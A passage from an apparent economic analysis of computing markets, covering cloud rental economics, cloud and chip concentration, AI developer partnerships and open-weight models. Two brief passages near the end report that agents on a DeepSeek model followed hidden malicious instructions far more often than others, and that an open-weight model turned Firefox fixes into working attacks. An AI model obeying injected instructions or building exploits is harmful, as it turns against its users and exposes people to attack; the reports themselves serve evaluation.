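Bresnahan and colleagues found a similar pattern at Microsoft in the 1990s. The company set up a separate internet group, which grew to more than 4,000 people, and then merged it back into the rest of the firm. Microsoft won the market for web browsers but ended up with only a small role in mass-market computing on the internet. Both companies remained highly profitable in their old businesses. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens to dominant firms, but they show that a firm can keep control of its own platform and still lose control of the industry because customers' new spending goes elsewhere.

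### Microsoft and Intel

According to the US Census Bureau, 8 per cent of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51 per cent in 2000. Dozens of companies made personal computers, and competition kept prices close to cost. Buyers could switch makers and keep the same programs, which had never been as easy for mainframe customers.

But the programs needed Microsoft's operating system, and most of the machines had Intel processors. In 1999 the judge in the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that its share of operating systems for Intel-compatible computers had been above 90 per cent for a decade and at least 95 per cent in the latest years. Programmers wrote for the system with the most customers, which attracted more customers because they wanted the widest choice of programs. The judge cited a 1997 Microsoft study, which found that the company could have charged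 $49 for an upgrade to Windows 98 but would earn the most at $89, the price it chose.

This is like the one-supplier town from the first section, but with many competing shops added. Many firms sold computing, and it got cheaper every year. Cheaper hardware brought Microsoft more customers without the company having to make computers. Drucker had been right that the money would be in the things that made computing usable.

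Microsoft's control was also narrower than a computer utility's would have been. The company could charge more for the next version of Windows, but it could not easily shut down a computer someone already owned or decide what they wrote on it. Linux, an operating system that anyone could copy for free, took much of the market for servers, the computers that supply data and programs to other computers.

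### Why people who could own machines chose to rent

In August 2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour over the internet, at 10 cents for the smallest. Three cents bought 18 minutes, enough for about a trillion additions, compared with Greenberger's figure of 30,000 in 1964. Microsoft and Google followed, and the business became known as cloud computing. Its customers could all afford computers of their own, so Grosch's law does not explain its success.

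Many computers are idle most of the time. Suppose a company can own a server for $3,000 a year, including power and space, or rent an identical one for 60 cents an hour. Owning costs 34 cents an hour if the server is always busy. Suppose also that the company needs 100 servers for a tenth of the year and ten the rest of the time.

| Yearly cost | 100 servers needed all year | 100 needed for a tenth of the year, ten otherwise |
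|---|---|---|
| Own 100 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Rent all | $525,600 | $99,864 |
| Own ten, rent the rest | $503,040 | $77,304 |

Renting machines costs 75 per cent more per hour than owning them, but still saves two thirds of the money when demand comes in peaks. Buying is cheaper for a company that keeps its machines above 57 per cent utilisation. The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to run AI models on its own hardware.

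A cloud company can keep its machines busier because its customers' peaks come at different times. Online shops are busiest before Christmas, and tax software is busiest in the weeks before the filing deadline. Insull kept his Chicago power stations busy in the same way.

Staff are expensive for small users too. A company that pays one administrator $100,000 a year to run ten servers spends $10,000 per server on staff, more than three times the price of the server. In a large data centre, one administrator can run hundreds or thousands of machines. A young company that rents also doesn't have to guess how many customers it will have. If it buys 100 servers and the product fails, it loses the money, but if it rents them, it can stop paying within the hour.

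All of this depended on cheap communication. Baran complained in 1967 that the lines cost more than the computing. By 2006 companies already paid for fast internet connections, which carried many users' data on the same lines, so using a rented computer added almost nothing to their transmission costs. Most people now use a computer they own, often a phone, to reach services running on rented machines, so it is misleading to ask whether the personal computer or the utility won.

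Some large users behave as Drucker expected steel mills to. In the mid-2010s, the file-storage company Dropbox moved most of its customers' files from Amazon's cloud to its own equipment, and it reported that this saved about $75 million over two years. Owning equipment is cheapest when needs are large and steady, as Dropbox's were.

### Who controls the cloud

Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20 per cent and Google's at 13 per cent. The three companies' market shares contribute 1,410 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and since the other suppliers are all much smaller, the total is probably below 1,500. By the American standard the world market is moderately concentrated, and it is far less concentrated than the computer market was in 1967. All three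 companies also hold stakes in leading AI developers.

National markets can be more concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in a cloud investigation completed in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google received 5 to 10 per cent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three companies add 1,825 to the index, enough that the market would count as highly concentrated.

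The CMA's findings on switching are better evidence of control than market shares. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier each year. Cloud companies charged customers to move their data out, and each had its own versions of services such as databases, so a customer who left might have to rewrite its software. The CMA also found that Microsoft charged rival cloud companies more for some of its software than it charged on its own cloud, which made the rivals less attractive to firms that rely on that software.

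Customers may rarely switch because they are satisfied. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also stopped charging for data transfers by customers leaving altogether. But the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. If customers could leave easily, competitors would normally have cut prices to win them, bringing those returns down. The CMA recommended investigating whether both companies should come under a British law that lets the regulator set rules for powerful digital firms.

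Cloud companies have more control over their customers than Microsoft had over personal computer users. A business that found a new version of Windows too expensive could keep using the old one, whereas a business that stops paying its cloud bill loses the use of the machines at once. The computer utility would have created the same dependence, but Greenberger had considered regulating its prices, and cloud prices are not regulated.

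### How the forecasters did

The forecasters correctly predicted that businesses would rent computing from distant machines, and they foresaw many of its uses. Greenberger described shops that check a customer's credit instantly, stock exchanges run by computer, and catalogue shopping from a terminal. But the forecasters expected the change too soon. Irwin's 10-year forecast ended in 1976 and Drucker's 20-year forecast in 1987, when companies were buying personal computers in large numbers. Amazon's service came about 40 years after their forecasts.

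The forecast of a computer utility was 40 years early, which made it wrong for most practical purposes. Anyone who invested in computer utilities in 1968 would have lost money, as many investors did when technology shares collapsed soon afterwards. GE's time-sharing division had never made a profit when GE refused $200 million for it. If a regulator had granted one computer utility a monopoly, it might have protected that utility from competition by minicomputers and personal computers. The FCC's decision not to regulate data processing was therefore valuable, even though the FCC had no better forecast than anyone else.

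Their main mistake was to treat the cost advantage of large machines over small ones as permanent. Grosch's law was well supported when Selwyn tested it, but the technology it described lasted about another decade. Whether people bought or rented computing depended on its cost relative to communication, and Baran was the only one of the four to put that relation at the centre. People bought machines when computing fell in price faster than communication, and they could rent again once communication also became cheap.

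Greenberger expected one or two giant firms, which is surprisingly close to the situation in Britain, where two companies have most of the cloud market. His reasoning was more accurate than Grosch's law. He thought programming would be the large cost, and modern cloud companies do spend heavily on software that only their own customers can use and that does much to keep those customers from leaving.

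Baran's proposed remedies have stayed relevant the longest. In 1967 he asked for free exchange between systems, which is close to what the CMA found missing in 2025. The European Union's Data Act is due to ban cloud companies from charging customers for switching from January 2027. Customers would still have to rewrite programs that depend on one company's services, which is a larger obstacle than the charges. Selwyn's firms also had to rewrite programs when they changed computers in the 1960s.

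## Control of the chips, networks and customers around a cheap service

Computing gets cheaper every year, yet Amazon and Microsoft have earned high returns from renting it out. Similarly, competition kept personal computers cheap while the operating system was very profitable. In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor generalised from such cases, arguing that when one layer of a supply chain becomes cheap and interchangeable, profit tends to move to a neighbouring layer that is still scarce. Bargaining power usually moves with it.

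### How a saving in one layer becomes profit in another

Suppose watching a film at home requires a connection, which many companies sell at cost, and the film itself, which belongs to one studio. Nobody watches at a combined price of $20, and each $1 reduction adds 1,000 viewings. The studio has no costs.

| | Connection costs $8 | Connection costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Studio's most profitable price | $6 | $9 |
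| Total price to the viewer | $14 | $11 |
| Viewings | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Studio's profit | $36,000 | $81,000 |

Viewers get half of the $6 saving, and the studio takes the other half by charging more for the same film. The connection companies gain nothing. If other studios had equally good films, competition would push the price of a film towards zero and viewers would pay little more than $2. Profit therefore moves to the neighbouring layer only if that layer is hard to copy.

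The rule is easy to apply with hindsight, because some layer always earns more than the rest. A fair test requires naming the scarce layer in advance and then tracking its profit margins. The rule fails if those margins stay flat or shrink while the cheap layer gets cheaper. It is of little use if a shortage raises them for a year or two and new factories then reverse the increase.

### Internet bandwidth

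In the 1990s the technology writer George Gilder forecast that optical fibre would make bandwidth, the capacity to carry data, almost free. Frances Cairncross of *The Economist* argued in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that distance would stop determining the cost of communication. Telephone companies raised billions of dollars to lay fibre, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

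By one widely quoted estimate, less than 3 per cent of American long-distance fibre was in use in 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest builders, went bankrupt that year. The price of transit, which one network buys from another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, fell by about 36 per cent a year between 1998 and 2015, almost the same rate as for computing. William Norton, a consultant who surveyed network operators, put it at $1,200 a month for each megabit per second in 1998 and 63 cents in 2015.

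Gilder and Cairncross were therefore right about the price, but the companies that gained most from it were those with large audiences. Craig Labovitz and colleagues measured traffic between networks and found that thousands of networks accounted for half of it in 2007, but only about 150 did in 2009. According to TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks cables, internet backbone companies still accounted for most of the demand for international bandwidth in 2016. Mauldin (2026) reports in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that by 2025 content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, used 75 per cent of international bandwidth. This measure includes data that a company copies between its own data centres, so it overstates these companies' share of what people watch and read.

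These companies also began to own the cables. Google invested in its first submarine cable, which opened in 2010. Content companies had an interest in 20 submarine cables in 2017 and over 60 in 2026, according to *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are now building private networks between their data centres too.

Google and Meta had their audiences before they owned cables, so the cables were not what made them powerful. Cheap transit also helped their smaller rivals, who could reach the whole world without laying cables. But it gave the companies with audiences a cheap input and left the companies that carried the data with little power over them. Content delivery networks, which store copies of videos and web pages close to viewers, depend on a few large customers. *An Update on the Latest CDN Industry Trends* (2026)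 estimates that fewer than 50 customers provide 75 per cent of the revenue of independent delivery networks. Amazon and Sony provided about 42 per cent of the revenue of one such network, Limelight, in early 2023. The company, by then renamed Edgio, went bankrupt the next year.

Like audiences, the line into the home stayed scarce, because few American households had more than one or two providers to choose from. In 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast, the largest cable company, for a direct connection to its network after Netflix's videos slowed down for Comcast's customers. Transit was almost free by then, but Netflix could reach those customers only through Comcast.

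### How the AT&T settlement moved the boundary

American law had already dealt with a similar problem in telephones. Until 1984 AT&T owned about four fifths of the country's local lines, carried nearly all long-distance calls and made most of the equipment. Microwave radio had made long-distance links cheap enough for rivals such as MCI to build their own. But MCI's customers still needed AT&T's local lines to make a call, and AT&T could decide how good that connection was.

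The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect in January 1984, AT&T gave up its local lines to seven regional companies and kept the long-distance and equipment businesses. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to about 55 per cent in 1994. Calls also became cheaper, partly because the Federal Communications Commission moved some of the cost of local lines from per-minute prices to a fixed monthly fee.

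The settlement separated long-distance service, which was competitive, from the scarce local lines, which remained a monopoly in each region. Congress let the regional companies back into long distance in 1996, and mergers reduced the seven to three by the end of 2006. One of them, SBC, bought what remained of AT&T in 2005 for about $16 billion and took its name. The rule would have predicted that a local company would buy the long-distance one, since long-distance calls had become cheap and nearly every home still had only one telephone line.

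### Solar panels

A solar panel cost around $2 per watt of capacity in 2010 and about 10 cents in 2024. A household can own a solar panel, unlike a long-distance call.

Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of its grid's capacity. Households, farms and factories bought most of them with little subsidy, after the price of grid power had risen steeply. The panels improved their owners' access to electricity and made them less dependent on the power company. The poorest customers cannot afford panels, however, and the grid now has to recover its large fixed costs from fewer sales, which has made electricity more expensive for some of those who could not buy panels.

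Solar panel manufacturing, by contrast, became concentrated in China, which had over 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of production, the International Energy Agency reported in 2022. The rule would lead us to expect high profits there, but the largest Chinese makers lost money in 2024. LONGi lost about 8.6 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Many Chinese companies compete in the industry, and any of them can buy the machines to build another factory.

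Polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most solar panels, was briefly the scarce layer. Its price rose from under $10 a kilogram in 2020 to nearly $40 in 2022, and Daqo, a large producer, made a profit of $1.8 billion that year. Producers then built so many new plants that in 2024 the price fell to about $5 and Daqo lost $345 million. Profit moved to the scarce layer, as the rule predicts, but the scarcity lasted only about as long as it took to build a plant.

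The Chinese government could restrict exports, which would slow new installations but leave existing panels working. The inverter, which converts a panel's current for household use, is more vulnerable because many inverters are connected to the internet. In November 2024 a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark of the United States and Deye of China, ended with some inverters in the United States and elsewhere being switched off remotely, even though their owners had bought them outright.

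### Who owns the AI chips

AI models are becoming cheap to use, and several companies sell similar ones. If the rule holds, profit should move to whatever these companies all need and cannot easily replace. The obvious candidates are the chips that models run on and the products through which people use them.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if the other four had equal shares, the five companies would add about 1,150 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so ownership is at least moderately concentrated. Epoch AI counts chips that a company rents out as that company's, and it infers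 many of its figures from analysts' estimates and financial reports.

The developers of the best-known models own very few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Capacity in use, in H100 equivalents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
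| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mainly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mainly its own |

The five developers were using about 6 million H100 equivalents out of roughly 20 million in the world. Much of the remaining capacity serves other customers, including companies that host rival models, and this limits the developers' control. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a larger share within a few years.

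Governments also have some control over this layer. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and, with its allies, exports of the machines that make them. Epoch AI's page *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But smugglers evade the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

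### Nvidia's margin

Chip design is more concentrated than chip ownership. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing capacity in use at over 66 per cent in late 2025. That share alone contributes more than 4,300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents on each dollar of sales, while Anthropic made an operating loss in its third quarter. Nvidia's gross margin was up slightly from 73.4 per cent a year earlier, although the price of a fixed level of AI performance fell more than tenfold over that year.

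This is what the rule predicts, but it does not prove that cheap tokens caused the profit. Nvidia's gross margin was already about 65 per cent in the year to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A boom in demand would have raised the price of a scarce chip even if token prices had not fallen. Chip rental prices also rose in 2026, which fits either explanation.

Nvidia also depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production, so memory and packaging were the bottlenecks. Suppliers were responding to the shortage, as the polysilicon makers did, and TSMC's packaging capacity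 grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Nvidia has been reserving supply in advance, which makes it harder for a rival chip designer to find spare capacity. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about ten months of its revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Cloud companies as suppliers, shareholders and shops

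Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of it, offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon does the first three and also develops its own models, though less successful ones.

Google and Amazon hold large but limited stakes in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, according to court documents, Google held about 14 per cent of the company, with no votes and no seat on the board. Fortune estimated Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens, but Rijo (2026) reports that contracts published in October cap it at 12 per cent.

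The contracts may give these companies more influence than the shares do. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Part of an investor's money also comes back as sales. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia's November 2025 agreement to invest up to $15 billion between them came with a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

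Cloud companies also bring Anthropic customers. Sales through their marketplaces, where a business can add Claude to its existing cloud bill, made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The marketplace handles billing and much of the contact with the customer, who can choose a different model from the same list.

Anthropic has some bargaining power because it can play its suppliers off against one another. Its Amazon commitment works out at about $11 billion a year, little more than it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. All three of the largest clouds sell its models, and any that dropped them would lose customers who want Claude. OpenAI depended almost entirely on Microsoft for computing until 2025 but now rents from several companies.

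### Operating systems, search and office software

For ordinary users, the scarce layer may be the software and devices they already use. Google puts AI answers above its search results and Gemini on Android phones. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base a new version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant, on Google's models. Microsoft sells Copilot inside the office software that hundreds of millions of people use at work.

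A company with such a product can bundle AI into it and raise its price. Microsoft did so in Australia in a year when the cost of inference fell steeply. It added Copilot to its personal office subscription and raised the yearly price from A$109 to A$159. The country's competition authority sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

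But companies that control widely used software cannot always get its users to adopt their AI products. By January 2026 Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot subscriptions for work, equal to about 3 per cent of the more than 450 million people with its business office software. OpenAI reached about a billion users without an operating system, a search engine or an office suite. People sought out ChatGPT when it was clearly better than what came with their phones. Distribution seems to matter most when competing products are about equally good, so defaults may matter more as models become more alike.

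### What competition authorities have done

Regulators have examined the partnerships closely and blocked none of the main ones. Britain's CMA decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The CMA ruled only on whether merger law applied, so its decisions do not establish that the partnerships are harmless.

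In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to consult on or control some decisions, a share of revenue, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies confidential information about competitors. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

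Authorities have gone further on distribution. An American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying phone makers and browsers to make it the default. Those payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In September 2025 Mehta banned Google from making exclusive contracts for search and extended the ban to its Gemini app, so that it could not repeat the strategy with AI. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He let it keep its Chrome browser and go on paying to be the default, and later limited those contracts to one year. Google appealed. Like the AT&T settlement, the order is meant to stop the owner of a scarce layer from favouring itself in the next one, but it doesn't split the two layers between separate companies, as that settlement did.

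In December 2025 the European Commission opened a case about Meta's rules that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Later that month Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rules while it investigated. Western authorities have given chips less attention. China's market regulator said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, but the announcement came during a trade dispute between China and the United States, so the finding is weak evidence about competition.

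### Signs that the scarce layers are loosening

Customers have a strong reason to avoid a supplier that charges four times its costs, and some of the largest have designed their own chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps make, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter's shipments equalled about half of all the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses TPUs as well as Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so it can move some of its work when one becomes too expensive.

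Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter. One small drop could reflect the cost of introducing a new product, but several more while demand stayed strong would be evidence against the idea that Nvidia's position is hard to copy.

Custom chips may not free developers from dependence on a few suppliers. TPUs need the same scarce memory and packaging as GPUs, and TSMC makes them too. Developers can also take on debt to get them. Rijo reports that $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, with 9 per cent interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the whole sum at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years.

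New cloud suppliers have somewhat weakened the largest ones. Nvidia's data centre sales to customers other than the biggest cloud and internet companies nearly tripled in a year, and their share of the total rose from about 31 to 44 per cent. These customers include CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialise in renting out AI chips. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, rents capacity to Anthropic and even to Google. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) describes AI developers as becoming large owners of infrastructure, while the shortage of chips and memory draws investment into the companies that supply them.

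How long the shortage lasts depends on demand. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, chip owners can charge more even if there are many of them. Solar makers could end their shortage in about two years by building new polysilicon plants, but AI needs new capacity in processors, memory, packaging, data centres and electricity at about the same time.

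Businesses can also change models more easily than clouds, since many model developers accept requests in nearly the same format. Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could do much of their work. Switching gets harder once a company has connected an agent to its email, files and internal software, and the cloud and office software companies already hold most of that data.

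Nvidia, the leading chip designer, gains when models are cheap and plentiful because they all need chips to run. In 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. The purchase would give Nvidia a large role in distributing the models that are meant to free users from the leading AI companies.

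## Open-weight models and running AI without the leading companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model from a site such as Hugging Face and run it without asking the company that made it. The downloaded model would keep working even if every leading developer raised its prices. But few people have the machines to run the strongest open-weight models, which are published by a handful of mostly Chinese companies.

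### What a publisher gives away and what it keeps

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, train it further on their own data, or sell access to it. The maker cannot later raise the price or cut them off, just as Microsoft could not easily shut down a personal computer that someone already owned.

Licences limit how some open-weight models can be used. Epoch AI (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as unrestricted, but Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Such terms can deter companies that can be taken to court, but they don't prevent a downloaded model from running.

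Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of AI uses with little commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language. East African farmers can get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf, even without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, argues that neither group could have rented what it needed.

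Open-weight models also let criminals use AI outside the leading companies' control. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was used to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. OpenAI or Anthropic can ban a customer who tries this, but Z.ai cannot stop someone who already has the weights from using the model.

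Publishers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. By Mozilla's count, none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild these models or check whether benchmark questions were in the training data.

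Further training can fit a model to a company's own work, but few companies do it. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese report on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, says that 10 per cent of AI developers did so in 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier, and that 91 per cent of those that did relied on an outside partner. One example is Cursor, an American maker of programming software, which built on a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor can keep its copy indefinitely, but it has no right to the next version and still needs access to chips to run the current one.

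### Many sellers of the same model

Most users of open-weight models pay a host, a company that runs the model and charges by the token. Suppose a host rents eight chips for $22 an hour and they process 100 million tokens in that time, which comes to 22 cents per million. If it charges 50 cents, another host can offer the same model for 40, and the price keeps falling until it is just above 22 cents. If one host then writes software that doubles the output of its chips, its cost drops to 11 cents and it can undercut the others until they do the same. Customers get nearly all of the saving. The developer of a closed model can keep more of such a saving, because customers who want a lower price have to accept a different model.

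Hosts of open-weight models can operate on thin margins because someone else paid for the training. Their number has kept growing, with OpenRouter counting 131 on its marketplace by November 2026, up from 78 a year earlier.

Price records fit this account. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) logged the listed prices of 421 paid models every day from 22 August to 19 November and found 732 changes, 709 of them to open-weight models. Nearly half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6 per cent of the closed ones. About four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price, so hosts were raising prices as well as cutting them. The log doesn't record why, but temporary discounts to fill idle chips would produce this pattern.

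Demirer and colleagues note that hosts of the same model differ in speed, reliability and how much text a request can contain. A host can also compress a model to fit on fewer chips, which makes it somewhat less accurate, and customers cannot see this on a price list. In 2025 Moonshot published a test for checking other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model, because their results varied.

Hosting may also be more concentrated than it appears from the number of hosts. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* repeats statements by two large hosts, Together AI, which says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks, which says it handles more than 40 trillion a day. Together that is about 1,600 trillion a month. According to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), another Chinese account of the Menlo survey, companies'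 total use of open-weight models had reached 2,900 trillion tokens a month. If both figures count the same kind of traffic, the two hosts handle more than half of it. But a Fireworks customer can find the same model at another host within an hour, which an Anthropic customer cannot do.

### Why buyers pay more than they seem to need to

Demirer and colleagues showed that open-weight models handled only a minority of tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in 2025, despite their much lower prices. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models there handled 80 per cent of tokens and brought in more than 95 per cent of revenue, even though they cost six times as much on average and open-weight models usually caught up with their benchmark scores in three to six months.

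Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers bought a closed model when an open-weight one scored higher and cost less. If all those customers had switched, the average price would have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Applied to the whole market, this implies a saving of about $24.8 billion in 2025, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion using other estimates of the market's size.

That is a lot to extrapolate from a marketplace with under 1 per cent of the market. The calculation also treats every difference in price as wasted money. Suppose a company spends $20,000 a year on a closed model and could cut this to $6,000 by switching. If adapting and testing its software takes $15,000 of an engineer's time, and a better model will appear within the year, it is sensible not to switch. Nagle and Yue accept that customers may have good reasons for not switching, and describe their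 figure as the value those customers place on whatever price and benchmarks don't capture.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Their measure of ability may miss real differences in quality, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or poorer customer support. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi, 2026), a commentary on their study, adds guarantees of uptime and connections to other software as possible reasons. It also reports that measured ability alone explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in price between models, and that which company made the model explains more.

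Surveys suggest that buyers change models for several reasons. Willison (2024) quotes a Menlo survey in which organisations that moved to a new model gave security and safety as a reason (46 per cent) about as often as price (44 per cent) or performance (42 per cent). In Menlo's 2025 survey, reported by BigDATAwire, only 11 per cent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the company they already used.

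Security rules are a particular obstacle for Chinese models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, mainly because of where users' data might go. A DeepSeek model running on an American host's machines sends nothing to China, but a cautious purchasing department may treat it the same as DeepSeek's own products. Other weaknesses are in the model itself and remain wherever it runs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents running on leading American models.

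### Tokens and dollars in 2026

Open-weight models gained users quickly in 2026, but estimates of their growth differ widely. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly report on companies' AI spending, draws on a September survey of about 400 American decision-makers. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from Databricks, a data company whose customers can use both open-weight and closed models.

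| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2025 to September 2026 | 11% to 19% | 6% to 4% |
| Blake, on Databricks | July to November 2026 | 7.3% to 30.9% | Not given |
| OpenRouter | December 2025 to late November 2026 | 31% to 78% | Just over a quarter at the end |

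Menlo Ventures has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, whose share of companies' spending on model access rose from 40 to 55 per cent in the same report. As an Anthropic shareholder, Menlo has a financial interest in its conclusion that money follows capability. Its figures are at least consistent with one another. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026) gives Menlo's average prices as 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones. If open-weight models handle 19 per cent of tokens at those prices, they receive 4 per cent of the money.

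A developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, while a large company may have a yearly contract, a security review and staff trained on one product. Usage on OpenRouter is therefore a poor guide to how much most companies use open-weight models today, but it may show what they will do when switching becomes easier.

OpenRouter attributes the surge to agents, which open-weight models became good enough to run during the year. This explains part of the 2025 puzzle. A model that scores almost as well as the leader may still fail at a long task, and a model that fails isn't worth using even at a tenth of the price. Once it succeeds, a customer with millions of routine tasks has a strong reason to switch. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes the balance between open and closed models in similar terms, and adds that Lambert still pays for the best closed models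 because they keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Closed models still earn most of the money because customers still use them for that work. Anthropic accounted for about 12 per cent of the tokens processed through OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending there, according to an analysis that Fortune (2026) reported in August.

### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models as of 3 December 2026 on an index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed.

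Epoch AI, using its own index, reported an average lag of four months from January to late May 2026. The two results are closer than they look. If a new open-weight leader comes out every four months and is two months behind at release, the lag grows to six months before the next one arrives and averages four. Epoch AI's estimate was about three months in October 2025, so by its measure the gap had widened slightly, as Stewart notes.

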